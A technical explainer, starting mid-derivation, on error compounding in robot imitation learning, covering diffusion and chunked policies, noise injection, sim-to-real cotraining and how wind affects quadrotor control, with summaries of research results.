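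$$p_{h+1}=(1.25+a)\,p_h\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{h+1}=(a-0.9375)\,p_h .$$

$p$ shrinks only if $a$ is between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$ for the first robot and between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$ for the second, so no value of $a$ works for both. The best compromise is about $-0.156$, which makes $p$ grow by 9.4% per step in either robot. With no correction ($a=0$), the first robot's $p$ grows by 25% per step. Both robots are stable on their own, so the learner could avoid the problem by sending no commands at all, but then it would not imitate the expert.

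The initial error arises in a separate region where half of the runs start. There, the expert applies a complicated function of the state to bring the robot to the origin. The learner gets this function slightly wrong, so the robot arrives with a small nonzero $p$, which then grows.

With $N$ demonstrations, the learner can reduce its on-expert error to the order of $\varepsilon_N=N^{-s/k}$, where $s$ describes the smoothness of the complicated function and $k$ its number of inputs. But for every method that produces what Simchowitz and colleagues call a simple policy, at least one robot in the family has an execution error of at least

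$$c\,\min\left\{1.05^{H}\varepsilon_N,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}.$$

Here $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ are upper limits on the slope and curvature of the learned policy. The second term caps the bound, and the cap is lower for policies that can react more sharply. If $s=k$, so that $\varepsilon_N=1/N$, the number of demonstrations needed to keep the bound constant doubles with every 14 extra steps. The result applies to both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner cannot try out actions on the robot.

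Error growth is worse when the robot is unstable without its expert. For a suitable family of such robots, the factor becomes $2^H$, and this bound applies to every method and every kind of policy.

### Policies that escape the bound

In this theorem, a simple policy is a smooth function of the current state, possibly with added noise whose distribution is the same in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a one-dimensional robot, $x_{h+1}=\xi r x_h+u_h$, where $r>1$ is known but $\xi$ may be $+1$ or $-1$. The command $u_h=-rx_h$ sets the deviation to zero if $\xi=+1$ and multiplies its size by $2r$ if $\xi=-1$.

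A policy can alternate between $-rx$ and $+rx$, so that one of two successive commands removes the deviation. It can also work out $\xi$ from the robot's last response. Or it can choose between the two commands at random, which leaves a 1 in 1,024 chance that any deviation remains after ten steps, although any that does remain is very large. A deterministic policy that switches abruptly between the two commands as $x$ changes can also work.

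Diffusion policies are not simple in this sense, because the spread of their actions can vary with the state. Policies that execute action chunks are not simple either, because most of their actions depend on an earlier observation. This suggests that diffusion policies can help even when the expert uses only one strategy, which fits the doubts Pan and colleagues raised about the usual explanation.

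But a policy that is not subject to one lower bound on error can still perform poorly. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a weaker bound for a broad class of random policies with smooth average actions, using an error measure that gives extra weight to rare large errors. In the worst case, the execution error of these policies either grows exponentially with task length or falls more slowly with new data than their error on states the expert visits.

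### Regression and diffusion in simulation

Simchowitz and colleagues also ran a four-dimensional version of their first robot in simulation. They trained regression and diffusion policies on 8,192 expert trajectories and ran them for up to 32 steps from 80 starting states spread over five training seeds. They measured the largest deviation along the direction missing from the expert data.

During training, the regression policy's validation loss fell while its deviation in operation rose, and the final policy had large compounding errors. A diffusion policy that predicted one action at a time did better. Diffusion policies that executed chunks of four or eight actions did better still, and their errors did not grow exponentially.

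Random commands, however, produced smaller deviations than any of the learned policies, because the robot was stable and damped the effect of each command. This confirms that the policies' own feedback caused the growth. It is not a reason to use random control, since the measure does not reflect whether the robot imitates the expert.

Zhang and colleagues tested chunking without diffusion by training regression policies with chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 actions on a six-dimensional version of the same system. All fitted the expert data almost perfectly, with training errors of at most $10^{-6}$. Errors still compounded when the policy took frequent observations, but chunking reduced the growth, so it helps even without a diffusion model, at least on this system.

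### Why action chunks help a stable robot

While a chunk runs, the policy cannot react to the deviation it is causing, so the robot's own damping has time to work. The drone from the worked example shows the effect. Suppose the policy still starts with $u=0.15x$, but predicts its later commands as if the drone followed $x_{h+1}=0.7x_h+u_h$. In those assumed dynamics the offset shrinks to 85% at each step, so the chunk contains the commands $0.15x_0$, $0.15\cdot0.85x_0$, $0.15\cdot0.85^2x_0$ and so on. The real drone, which follows $x_{h+1}=0.9x_h+u_h$, has this offset after $m$ commands:

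$$x_m=\left(4\cdot0.9^m-3\cdot0.85^m\right)x_0 .$$

| Actions executed per chunk | Offset multiplied by, per chunk | Initial offset of 1 mm after 96 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 108 mm |
| 2 | 1.07 | 29 mm |
| 4 | 1.06 | 3.9 mm |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.30 mm |
| 16 | 0.52 | 0.02 mm |

With eight actions per chunk, the offset shrinks even though the policy's implied model of the drone is still wrong.

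Zhang and colleagues prove a general version, in which the total squared distance between the learned and expert trajectories is at most a constant times the squared on-expert error, and the constant does not depend on the task length. The bound holds if the real robot is stable in open loop and the policy is stable in the dynamics that its chunks imply, which need not be close to the real ones. The executed chunk must also be longer than roughly $\log(\text{a polynomial in }L\text{ and }C)/\log(1/\rho)$. Because this length grows only logarithmically, fairly short chunks can be enough. Longer ones add little stability and delay the response to moving obstacles.

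The theorem concerns the number of actions the robot executes, so its guarantee does not apply to a policy that predicts 16 actions but executes only one before taking a new observation.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on Tool-Hang, the high-precision task that Pan and colleagues also used. They trained flow-matching policies on 100 trajectories from a deterministic expert and gave them the full state of the simulation. Executing somewhat longer action chunks raised success much more than predicting longer ones did, but success began to fall when the chunks were very long. Because of this setup, neither varied expert strategies nor missing information about the current state, two common explanations, can account for the gain.

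In Tool-Hang, a low-level controller tracked the policy's position commands. Chunking made a regression policy perform much worse on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with no such stabilising controller. The theorem therefore implies that a quadrotor policy should work better with chunks of position set-points than with chunks of raw rotor commands.

### Adding noise to the expert's actions

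For an unstable robot, the training data have to include the expert recovering from deviations. Changing the policy is not enough, because the $2^H$ bound applies to any method that learns only from ordinary expert runs. DAgger provides recovery data, but it needs an expert over several rounds and lets unfinished policies control the robot.

Noise injection is simpler. At each step the expert chooses a command $u$, and the robot executes $u+\sigma z$, where $z$ is random and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. The dataset records $u$. Some of the runs, typically half, have no added noise. Engineers then train the policy once, by ordinary behaviour cloning.

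In the worked example, the noise would push the drone off its line, so the recordings would show how the expert responds to nonzero offsets. A policy that followed the rule $u=0.15x$ would then have a higher training loss.

Uniform random noise is enough because of how deviations spread. Near the expert's path, a small deviation $\delta x_h$ approximately follows

$$\delta x_{h+1}=(F_h+G_hK_h)\,\delta x_h+\sigma G_h z_h .$$

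The matrices $F_h$ and $G_h$ describe how the robot responds to small changes in state and command, and $K_h$ describes how the expert corrects them. The noise and the policy's errors both enter through the commands, so their effects grow or shrink according to the same matrices. The noise therefore spreads the training data most widely in the directions where errors accumulate fastest. It adds little variation in some other directions, but small command errors also have little effect there.

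Zhang and colleagues prove that, with an equal mix of clean and noisy runs, the squared trajectory error is at most of the order of $H/\sigma^2$ times the squared on-expert error measured on that mix, where $H$ is the task length and $\sigma$ is the noise scale. This bound grows linearly with task length even if the robot is unstable on its own. The proof assumes that the dynamics, the expert and the learned policy are all smooth, that the expert keeps the robot stable, and that the noise stays below a limit set by the smoothness. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a related result for experts whose ordinary runs already vary enough in every direction.

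Both the clean labels and the clean runs matter. On HalfCheetah, the largest noise setting changed each command by about 0.4 on a scale from $-1$ to 1. Policies trained on the noisy commands failed badly, while those trained on the expert's intended commands improved. If all the runs are noisy, the data may never include the expert's exact noise-free path. In the worst case, this leaves a squared error of the order of $\sigma^4$, even if the policy fits its training data perfectly.

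For their benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained regression policies to imitate experts trained by reinforcement learning. They compared noise injection with DAgger and with DART, which also adds noise to the expert's actions but shapes it to match the learned policy's errors.

| Benchmark | Noise levels $\sigma$ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.01 to 1.0 | Large enough noise performed on par with DAgger and DART |
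| Humanoid, a simulated walking robot | 0.05 to 0.25 | Noise injection was reliable; DAgger and DART sometimes did worse |

Each run lasted 300 steps, and all the methods had the same total number of expert trajectories. DAgger and DART collected theirs in five rounds. Zhang and colleagues attribute DAgger's weaker results on Humanoid to poor runs by its partly trained policies, and DART's to overly aggressive noise.

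These comparisons involved neither diffusion policies nor drones. In a separate test on Tool-Hang, noise injection also helped a flow-matching policy. But noise injection can interfere with long action chunks, because the expert reacts to random pushes that come after the observation, and the policy cannot predict those reactions.

### Predicting controllers along with the actions

Chunking leaves the robot without feedback from the policy for several steps. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, analyse diffusion policies that predict a small feedback controller for each of those steps:

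$$u=\bar u+\bar K(x-\bar x).$$

The policy predicts a reference state $\bar x$, a command $\bar u$ for that state and a matrix $\bar K$ that corrects deviations from it. This lets the robot correct itself at every step, although the policy receives a new observation only once per chunk.

Block and colleagues bound the probability that the learned run differs from the expert's by at least $\delta$ at a given time, when one pairs the expert's and the policy's random choices as closely as possible. For a task with $B$ chunks, the bound is

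$$c\left(B\delta+\frac{1}{\delta^2}\sum_{b=1}^{B}W_b\right).$$

Here $W_b$ is the average distance between the expert's and the policy's distributions of controllers for chunk $b$, and $c$ depends on how well the controllers stabilise the robot. If every $W_b$ equals $w$ and $\delta$ is chosen to minimise the bound, the bound is proportional to $Bw^{1/3}$. It grows linearly with task length, but halving it requires reducing the policy's error eightfold.

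Unlike the theorems on simple policies and chunking, this result covers experts who choose at random between routes, and the expert need not be stable. But its conditions are demanding. During training, engineers must have a stabilising controller for every demonstration, which they can calculate if they know the dynamics, as they do in a simulator. The policy must receive the robot's state or observations that fully determine it. The policy also needs noise on its observations, both during training and when it runs.

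Block and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of a diffusion policy on a quadrotor, using a simulated one that moves in two dimensions and takes thrust and torque commands. They trained policies on 1, 3, 5 or 10 demonstrations from a planning program, with five seeds per setting. Policies that also predicted the correction matrices performed better at every number of demonstrations and every noise level. One demonstration with these matrices and strong training noise performed better on average than ten demonstrations with neither, although the results varied widely between seeds. Without the matrices, adding noise quickly made performance worse. The results support the theory, but the simulation did not include wind.

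### How the error falls with more data

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Learning for Diffusion Models*, bound how much reward a diffusion policy loses relative to its expert. For a single task with $N$ training examples, the loss is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C_F}{N}} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors and the effect of the time horizon. The number $C_F$ measures the complexity of the class of networks and generally rises with their size. Four times as much data halves the bound. For finite classes of policies, the best known bounds shrink faster, as $C_F/N$. Cheng and colleagues trace the difference to the step from noise-prediction error to the error in the distribution of actions, which takes a square root, and think a finer analysis might remove it.

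The general theorem covers several tasks at once. Small specialist policies learn from expert data, then act in their environments to produce more examples for one large policy. The number of expert examples needed depends on the complexity of the specialists, not the large policy. One term of the bound has a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as the task length. Xu and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning cannot avoid this quadratic dependence on task length in the worst case.

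The bound does not contradict the exponential growth that Simchowitz and colleagues found, because the two results concern different kinds of expert. Cheng and colleagues assume that the network class contains the ideal noise predictor for each specialist, and that the expert's actions have a smooth, spread-out probability distribution. The second assumption excludes deterministic experts, so the bound gives little assurance for a policy that imitates a deterministic flight planner.

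Their guarantees also cover only the tasks in training, as Cheng and colleagues point out. In a simulated cube-stacking task, their large diffusion policy succeeded in 44% of trials when only the scene's materials varied, as in training. It succeeded in 40% when the lighting also changed and 22% when the camera position changed as well.

### None of these guarantees covers new wind

These results all assume that the robot's dynamics $f$ are the same in training and deployment. Incremental stability compares two runs under the same $f$, and the theorems compare the learned policy with the expert under that $f$. Wind changes $f$, so bounds for new environments need other methods.

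A steady wind that the training data did not contain can push the drone off course even if the policy copies the expert perfectly. Suppose the policy correctly sends $u=0$ along the sideways axis, and the wind adds 1 cm per step:

$$x_{h+1}=0.9\,x_h+u_h+1\text{ cm}.$$

The offset settles at 10 cm because this wind has the same effect as a constant command error, and stability limits the offset such an error can cause. An expert who knew about the wind would send $u=-1$ cm, but no flight in still air contains that command.

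New dynamics can also turn a harmless policy error into a growing one. If the learned policy applies $u=0.08x$, then in training conditions each step multiplies the offset by 0.98, and 1 mm shrinks to 0.13 mm in 100 steps. If the airflow in the real hall weakens the drone's damping, so that the 0.9 in its dynamics becomes 0.95, the factor rises to 1.03 and 1 mm grows to 19 mm over the same number of steps.

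## Training in simulation and running on a real robot

Weaker damping and a steady wind are two of the many ways a real robot can differ from the simulator that supplied its training data. Engineers call the whole difference the sim-to-real gap. Wei and colleagues studied it in planar pushing, where a robot arm slides a T-shaped block across a tabletop to a target position and orientation. Their experiments cover four kinds of gap. The last column of the table is for the quadrotor from the earlier example, assuming it flies using a camera.

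| Gap | What differs | In the pushing study | Possible failure of the quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | How the scene looks | Simulated images have white light and no shadows | A shadow triggers the response to a pillar |
| Physics | How things move after the same command | A simulated block stops as soon as the pusher stops | The drone overshoots a turn |
| Action | How the demonstrators behave | A planning program pushes in simulation, a person on the real arm | The drone tries a planner's tight turns, which it cannot track precisely |
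| Task | The goal or the objects | In some tests, the simulated goal is up to 10 cm off | The drone flies accurately to the wrong place |

The visual gap is an observation shift, and the physics gap is a dynamics shift. An action gap can exist even with a perfect simulator, because it depends on who or what produced the demonstrations.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

Wei and colleagues trained diffusion policies on simulated and real demonstrations together, a method called cotraining. The loss is

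$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}},$$

where each term is the usual noise-prediction loss on one dataset. The mixing ratio $\alpha$ is the probability that a training example comes from the real data. Pooling 50 real and 2,000 simulated demonstrations without any weighting would give $\alpha=0.024$, so a higher value stops the simulated data from dominating.

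The experiments used 10, 50 and 150 real demonstrations, 500 and 2,000 simulated ones, and several mixing ratios. Each policy then made 20 attempts on the real arm, from the same 20 starting positions. An attempt succeeded if a human operator would not have adjusted the block any further.

With 10 real demonstrations and no simulated data, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, while the best policy cotrained on real and simulated data succeeded in 14. With 50 real demonstrations, cotraining raised the count from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy trained on real data alone succeeded in all 20 attempts, so cotraining could not improve the count.

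These counts slightly overstate cotraining's benefit because they come from the best of several mixing ratios, and 20 attempts leave a wide margin of error. But with 10 or 50 real demonstrations, cotraining beat real data alone at every ratio. A small share of real data was essential, since success fell steeply as $\alpha$ approached zero. Training on simulated data first and real data afterwards worked less well than mixing them.

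### Six controlled changes to the simulator

Wei and colleagues replaced the real arm with a second simulator so that they could control the sim-to-real gap exactly. The second simulator had warm light, shadows and more realistic physics, and its demonstrations came from humans. They tested each policy there in up to 200 trials.

In this setup they could also measure how the policies' error on unseen expert demonstrations fell with more data. With $N_S$ demonstrations from the original simulator and $N_T$ from the target simulator, the mean squared action error was roughly proportional to

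$$N_S^{-0.285}\,N_T^{-0.587}.$$

Doubling the target demonstrations therefore cuts the error by about a third, while doubling the simulated ones cuts it by 18%. Quadrupling the simulated data reduces the error about as much as doubling the target data. These figures are for on-expert error, however, and success levelled off as the simulated demonstrations increased to 4,000.

They then altered the simulated data in six ways, one at a time, always with 50 target and 2,000 simulated demonstrations.

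| Change | Gap | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | Visual | Every object's colour moved by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Random colours | Visual | Any colour at all |
| Camera position | Visual | Camera swung 45° around a point near the goal |
| Centre of mass | Physics | 6 cm off, in a block 16.5 cm tall |
| Goal | Task | 10 cm off |
| Object | Task | Six other shapes, and no T |

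Larger gaps generally lowered success. The policies were most sensitive to changes in physics and task, and least sensitive to changes in average colour. Changes in colour and mass can't be measured in the same unit, so this ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen.

A more direct test was to give the original simulator exactly the same physics as the target. The resulting policy did 15.5% better than one trained with the smallest physics gap in the series. Further errors in the centre of mass had less effect. Wei and colleagues expect physics to matter less in tasks where the robot holds an object firmly, because this leaves less room for simulation errors.

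### Why perfect rendering hurt

In the pushing study, removing the visual gap helped when the physics matched. Contrary to expectation, it made the policy slightly worse when the physics still differed.

This is because different physics require different actions. If a real block slides 1 cm after the pusher stops but a simulated block stops at once, the pusher should stop 1 cm earlier on the real table. If the images from both are identical and equally common in their datasets, a perfectly trained diffusion policy with $\alpha=0.25$ will choose the simulated stopping point three times out of four. Shadows in the real images let the policy tell the two cases apart.

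Two further results support this explanation. When Wei and colleagues kept the rendering perfect but added an input identifying which simulator the data came from, success recovered. They also trained small classifiers on the internal signals of four policies cotrained for the real arm. The classifiers distinguished simulation from reality with 100% accuracy using the encoded observations, and with 74% to 93% accuracy using the network's last layer, so the distinction remains almost until the network produces its output.

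Simulated data can still help a policy that behaves differently in each domain, because they cover situations missing from the real data. Wei and colleagues compared a cotrained policy's action chunks with the nearest examples in both datasets. In a run on the real arm, most of the nearest examples were real, with simulated ones in between, although the training set had ten times as many simulated demonstrations. This pattern fits the replay account if the policy uses simulated demonstrations where it has no suitable real one. This would also explain why success levels off once the simulated data cover the missing situations.

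### Similar but distinguishable

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found the same tension in three other tasks: fitting a nut, hanging a mug and putting a mug away. They argue that the outcome depends on how the network encodes simulated and real observations. If the encodings are far apart, the simulated actions do not influence the real robot. If they coincide, the policy samples actions meant for the wrong physics. Transfer works best when the encodings are close but still distinguishable.

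In their simulations, diffusion policies did worse on two of the three tasks when only the physics differed than when both the physics and the appearance differed. In the physics-only setting, closer encodings even tended to go with lower success.

Methods that only make simulated and real images look alike to the network can therefore backfire. *Generalizable Domain Adaptation for Sim-and-Real Policy Co-Training* (2025) presents one such method, which matches the network's encodings of simulated and real images during training. The paper acknowledges that the method addresses only the visual gap.

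Lei and colleagues instead combined two techniques. They trained the encoder to make its encodings of simulated and real data hard for a classifier to tell apart, and they gave the policy a separate label for the domain. At run time, the policy averages its noise predictions with and without the label. They trained it on 50 real and about 3,000 simulated demonstrations per task and tested it on a real arm. The results at the best of three mixing ratios were as follows.

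| Task | Real data only | Ordinary cotraining | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a nut | 11 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Putting a mug away | 8 of 30 | 16 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Hanging a mug | 6 of 30 | 13 of 30 | 18 of 30 |

Choosing the best ratio after the trials favours both cotraining methods. Over all three ratios and all three tasks, ordinary cotraining succeeded in 104 of 270 trials and the combined method in 147. But at the lowest ratio, the combined method did worse than ordinary cotraining at putting the mug away.

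### Using simulated data only at some noise levels

A label identifies the physics the policy faces. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (Wei, Pfaff and colleagues, 2026) instead excludes simulated actions from the part of training where they do harm. The method trains on flawed data, such as simulated or clumsy demonstrations, only at high noise levels, low noise levels or both, and on good data at every level. The diffusion policy needs no other changes.

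High noise levels are safe because noise hides the differences between datasets. Let $p_t$ and $q_t$ be the distributions of good and flawed action chunks after adding noise of size $\sigma_t$, and $p$ and $q$ the same distributions without noise. Then

$$d(p_t,q_t)\le\frac{D}{2\sigma_t}\,d(p,q),$$

where $D$ is the largest possible distance between two chunks and $d$ is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. This bound says nothing until the noise exceeds $D/2$. In practice much less noise can be enough, because robot motion consists mostly of slow changes.

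In both pushing datasets, the power of the motion at frequency $f$ falls roughly as $1/f^2$, whereas the added noise has equal power at all frequencies. The noise therefore hides the fastest movements first, and doubling $\sigma_t$ halves the highest frequency that remains visible. At high noise levels, only a chunk's overall route is visible, and a simulator can often get that right. For the quadrotor, the route might be which side of a pillar it passes.

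Another reason low noise levels can be safe for training on mismatched demonstrations is that the route is settled by that stage of denoising, and the network corrects each action mainly from the actions just before and after it. It can therefore still learn to grasp from demonstrations of the wrong task, as long as the short movements are right.

Wei, Pfaff and colleagues train a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a noisy chunk came from. The high-noise range starts at the lowest noise level where the classifier does little better than chance. They can set this threshold for a whole dataset or for each chunk.

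A maze experiment supports the idea that routes and fine movements come from different noise levels. The good data were 50 smooth paths and the flawed data 5,000 jittery ones. Cotraining and the new method both succeeded in more than 99% of trials, but the cotrained policy's average squared acceleration was twice as high. Wei, Pfaff and colleagues then trained a policy on only the jittery paths at high noise levels and only the smooth paths at lower ones. It succeeded in 99.0% of trials and moved as smoothly as the policy from the full method.

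*Ambient Diffusion Policy* reused the two simulators and datasets of the 2025 pushing study for its sim-to-real test, with 50 target demonstrations and 2,000 simulated ones. The best cotrained policy succeeded in 84.5% of 200 trials. Using the simulated data only at high diffusion noise levels gave 87.0% with one threshold for the whole dataset and 93.5% with a threshold for each chunk. The gain with a single threshold could easily be chance, but the gain with per-chunk thresholds is more convincing.

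Also allowing simulated data at low noise levels did not help, giving 92.0%. The explanation predicts this result, because the two simulators differ in the short contact movements that the policy learns at low noise levels. With 4,000 simulated and 50 target demonstrations, the method lost its advantage over cotraining.

In this experiment, the "real" side was also a simulator. The method also did better in tests on a physical arm, but the flawed data there came from other real robots. The method handles only differences in actions, and two attempts to extend it to differences in observations brought no improvement.

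### Navigation without real demonstrations

Cotraining needs real demonstrations, which are expensive to collect and, for a drone near obstacles, risky. In *NavDP*, Cai, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a navigation diffusion policy entirely in simulation and ran it on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots. A planning program with a full map of each scene produced about 56,000 routes through 1,244 scenes, totalling 363 km. The policy receives one colour and depth image and a goal, and predicts 24 waypoints.

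Cai and colleagues tried to narrow the visual gap between simulation and reality by randomising the lighting, the textures of walls, floors and doors, and the camera's height and tilt. They also cut off depth readings at 3 metres, in both simulation and operation, to reduce the mismatch between simulated and real depth cameras.

The simulator also supplied information about bad routes, which expert demonstrations never contain. Cai and colleagues rotated and blended the expert routes to produce unsafe ones, and trained a second output of the network, the critic, to predict a safety score for each. In simplified form, the score is

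$$V=-\sum_{k=0}^{T}\mathbf{1}(d_k<0.5\text{ m})+0.1\,(d_T-d_0),$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from waypoint $k$ to the nearest obstacle, $T$ is the last waypoint, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The first part counts waypoints that are too close to an obstacle, and the second rewards ending with more clearance than at the start. At run time the diffusion policy generates a batch of routes, and the robot follows the one with the highest predicted score.

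Performance dropped when Cai and colleagues stopped the robot from using the critic to choose routes. It dropped further when they left the critic out of training altogether, so learning to score routes also improves the shared network. Training the robot to roam without a goal contributed most to collision avoidance.

The amount of simulated data does not explain the whole result. Cai and colleagues retrained NoMaD, an earlier navigation diffusion policy, on their data and gave it depth images. In simulated roaming trials of at most 120 seconds, the retrained NoMaD lasted 33 to 44 seconds on average, depending on the robot, while NavDP lasted 96 to 105.

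NavDP reached its goal in 75% to 83% of simulated trials, depending on the robot. In scenes reconstructed from images of real places, the rate fell to between 53% and 66%. On real robots it was about 50%, with 20 trials per robot type.

Cai and colleagues then reconstructed the test laboratory in 3D by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many coloured, partly transparent blobs fitted to images. Adding about 4,000 simulated routes through this copy to the training data raised real-world success from 50% to 80%, but success fell slightly when these routes made up a larger share of the data. The 80% measures performance in a building the policy has adapted to, so the 50% is the better guide to performance in an unfamiliar one.

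Better images do not close the physics gap. EGO-Planner, a conventional planner that builds a map as it goes, succeeded in 86% of simulated trials on a wheeled robot but 53% on a four-legged one. Cai and colleagues blame the legged robot's delayed response to commands and its downward-tilted camera. NavDP, which corrects its route with every new image, succeeded in 83% on the same legged robot. But NavDP does not receive the robot's dimensions, so the robot's body can hit an obstacle that the camera clears.

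### Domain randomisation

The random lighting and textures in NavDP are examples of domain randomisation. Engineers choose a set of simulator settings $\xi$, such as mass, friction or brightness, and draw new values for each training run:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\,[\mathcal{L}_\xi(\theta)].$$

Domain randomisation widens the range of training environments to try to cover real conditions. It works best for properties of the environment that should not affect the robot's action, such as the colour of a wall.

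Settings that do affect the action are harder. Suppose the quadrotor's mass varies between 0.8 and 1.2 kg in training, and the policy commands thrust from its current position and speed alone. A regression policy would learn the average hovering thrust, which is right for a 1 kg drone but would let a 1.2 kg drone begin to accelerate downward at about 1.6 m/s². A diffusion policy would sample a thrust suited to some mass in the range, which may not match the drone's actual mass. As with the perfectly rendered block, the policy needs evidence of the physics it is operating under, which a drone's recent motion can provide.

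In *SOUS VIDE*, Low, Adang and colleagues (2024) built a drone policy on this principle. The policy is a set of small networks trained by behaviour cloning, rather than a diffusion policy, and it directly outputs thrust and rotation rates 20 times a second. The team reconstructed each flight area from a few minutes of video using Gaussian splatting. An expert program with access to the exact state and physics then flew a planned path in the simulator, with randomised drone parameters and starting positions. Like noise injection, the random starting positions add recoveries to the demonstrations.

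One network estimates the drone's thrust-to-mass properties from its recent motion and passes its internal signals to the network that issues commands. On the real drone, all five flights with this estimator succeeded and averaged 17 cm from the planned path. Without it, three of five succeeded and the flights averaged 65 cm from the path.

Low and colleagues made 105 real flights in all, in four scenes and without any real training flights. These are the results when they changed the conditions on the main course:

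| Condition | Flights with no collision and correct position and direction | Average distance from the path |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5 of 5 | 17 cm |
| Four people moving in view | 5 of 5 | 19 cm |
| Payload adding 30% to the weight | 5 of 5 | 20 cm |
| Light reduced by 60% | 4 of 5 | 24 cm |
| Gate, ladder and monitor removed, pillars covered | 0 of 5 | 49 cm |

The drone also completed all five flights past a leaf blower. In even dimmer light, it consistently drifted off course from the start. With the objects removed, it still reached the final position in four of five flights, but it flew too low and bumped into the covered pillars. Each policy learned a single place, and the training data varied the drone's physics and position but not the furniture, so this variation did not prepare the drone for a changed room.

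The drone coped with the payload, but there is little evidence that it did so by detecting the extra mass. The added weight should have lowered the estimated thrust-to-mass ratio from about 6.0 to 4.6, but the estimate stayed close to its usual value. Low and colleagues suspect that the estimator was compensating for errors in their simple thrust model.

Even an ideal estimator can express only the settings that the engineers chose to vary. In this simulator, those settings amount to a single ratio $c$ between thrust acceleration and throttle. If an unmodelled force gives the drone an extra acceleration $a$, the best-fitting value of the ratio is

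$$\hat c=c-\frac{z^\top a}{f},$$

where $f$ is the throttle and $z$ is a unit vector pointing downwards along the drone's body axis. An extra load or lift changes $\hat c$ because it acts along that axis. A sideways force on a level drone gives $z^\top a=0$, so the estimate does not change at all. Low and colleagues consider the limit acceptable because most extra forces in ordinary flight line up roughly with the thrust. A crosswind on a hovering drone does not, and the policy then has to correct the drift from its camera images and speed readings.

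## Wind and other forces absent from training

A crosswind on a hovering drone is a dynamics shift, because the same command now produces a different motion. Wind pushes a quadrotor mainly through drag. Huang (2026), in *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control*, models this drag as proportional to the difference between the wind velocity $w$ and the drone's own velocity $v$. The extra acceleration is then

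$$a_w=\frac{k}{m}(w-v),$$

where $m$ is the drone's mass and $k$ depends on its drag coefficient and rotor speeds. In Huang's simulations, an 8 m/s wind accelerates a 0.83 kg racing quadrotor by about 0.5 m/s² and a 27 g quadrotor by about 8 m/s². To hold its position, the racer has to tilt into the wind by about 3°, and the small drone by about 39°.

### What the observation history reveals

Engineers usually model wind as a steady part plus turbulence and gusts. The standard gust, which Huang also uses, rises smoothly to a peak and falls again:

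$$w_g(s)=w_m\sin^2\left(\frac{\pi s}{d_m}\right)\quad\text{for } s \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } d_m .$$

Here $s$ is how far the drone is into the gust, $w_m$ is the peak speed and $d_m$ is the gust's length. In an 8 m/s wind, a gust 5 metres long passes a hovering drone in about 0.6 seconds. The quadrotor in the running example takes an observation every 0.8 seconds, so the whole gust can pass between two observations.

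Turbulence is random, but each moment resembles the one before. In the Dryden model, a standard in aircraft design, the fluctuation along the wind direction follows

$$w_{h+1}=\varphi\,w_h+\sigma\sqrt{1-\varphi^2}\,z_h,\qquad \varphi=e^{-V\Delta/L},$$

where $V$ is the airspeed, $\Delta$ the time step, $L$ the length scale of the turbulence, $\sigma$ its strength and $z_h$ a standard normal random number. The von Kármán model, another standard, has relatively more power at high frequencies. With Huang's length scale of 10 metres and a wind of 8 m/s, $\varphi$ is 0.53 over 0.8 seconds. Even an exact measurement of the turbulence at the start of a chunk would predict only 28% of its variance at the end. A steady wind is much easier to handle, since an estimate stays valid for as long as the wind does.

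A policy can only estimate the wind if its observations contain the right quantities. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WAND*, define the disturbance as the acceleration that gravity and thrust do not explain:

$$a_w=a+g\,e_z-\frac{T}{m}\,n .$$

Here $a$ is the drone's acceleration, $g$ the strength of gravity, $e_z$ the upward direction, $T$ the thrust and $n$ the direction in which the rotors push. The policy therefore needs information about both the drone's acceleration and the size and direction of its rotors' thrust. Two position readings give a velocity but no acceleration. Three are enough in principle, but if the readings are taken at 10 Hz and each has an independent error of 1 cm, the calculated acceleration has a typical error of 2.4 m/s².

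Better sensors alone would not help a policy trained only in still air, because its data contain no wind-blown histories.

### Thrust commands and position set-points

The harm that wind does during a chunk depends on what the policy commands. Suppose it sends tilt and thrust commands for the whole chunk in advance, and a sideways disturbance of 1 m/s² begins just after the observation. Nothing corrects the drift, so after 0.8 seconds the drone is

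$$\tfrac12\times1\times0.8^2=0.32\text{ m}$$

off course and moving sideways at 0.8 m/s. A second uncorrected chunk would leave it 1.28 m off. This calculation assumes that a fast inner loop holds the commanded tilt. With raw rotor commands, the tilt could drift as well.

If the policy sends position set-points, a low-level controller can react within the chunk. A proportional-derivative controller pushes the drone back in proportion to its offset $x$ and damps its speed. With a position gain of 6 per second squared and a damping gain $c$, the offset follows

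$$\ddot x=a_w-6x-c\,\dot x .$$

The drone comes to rest where $6x=a_w$, which is 0.17 m off course for a disturbance of 1 m/s². With damping $c=4.9$ per second, just enough to prevent overshoot, it is 0.10 m off course after 0.8 seconds. An integral term, which adds a correction proportional to the accumulated offset, would eventually remove the remaining error, but it builds up too slowly to help much against a short gust.

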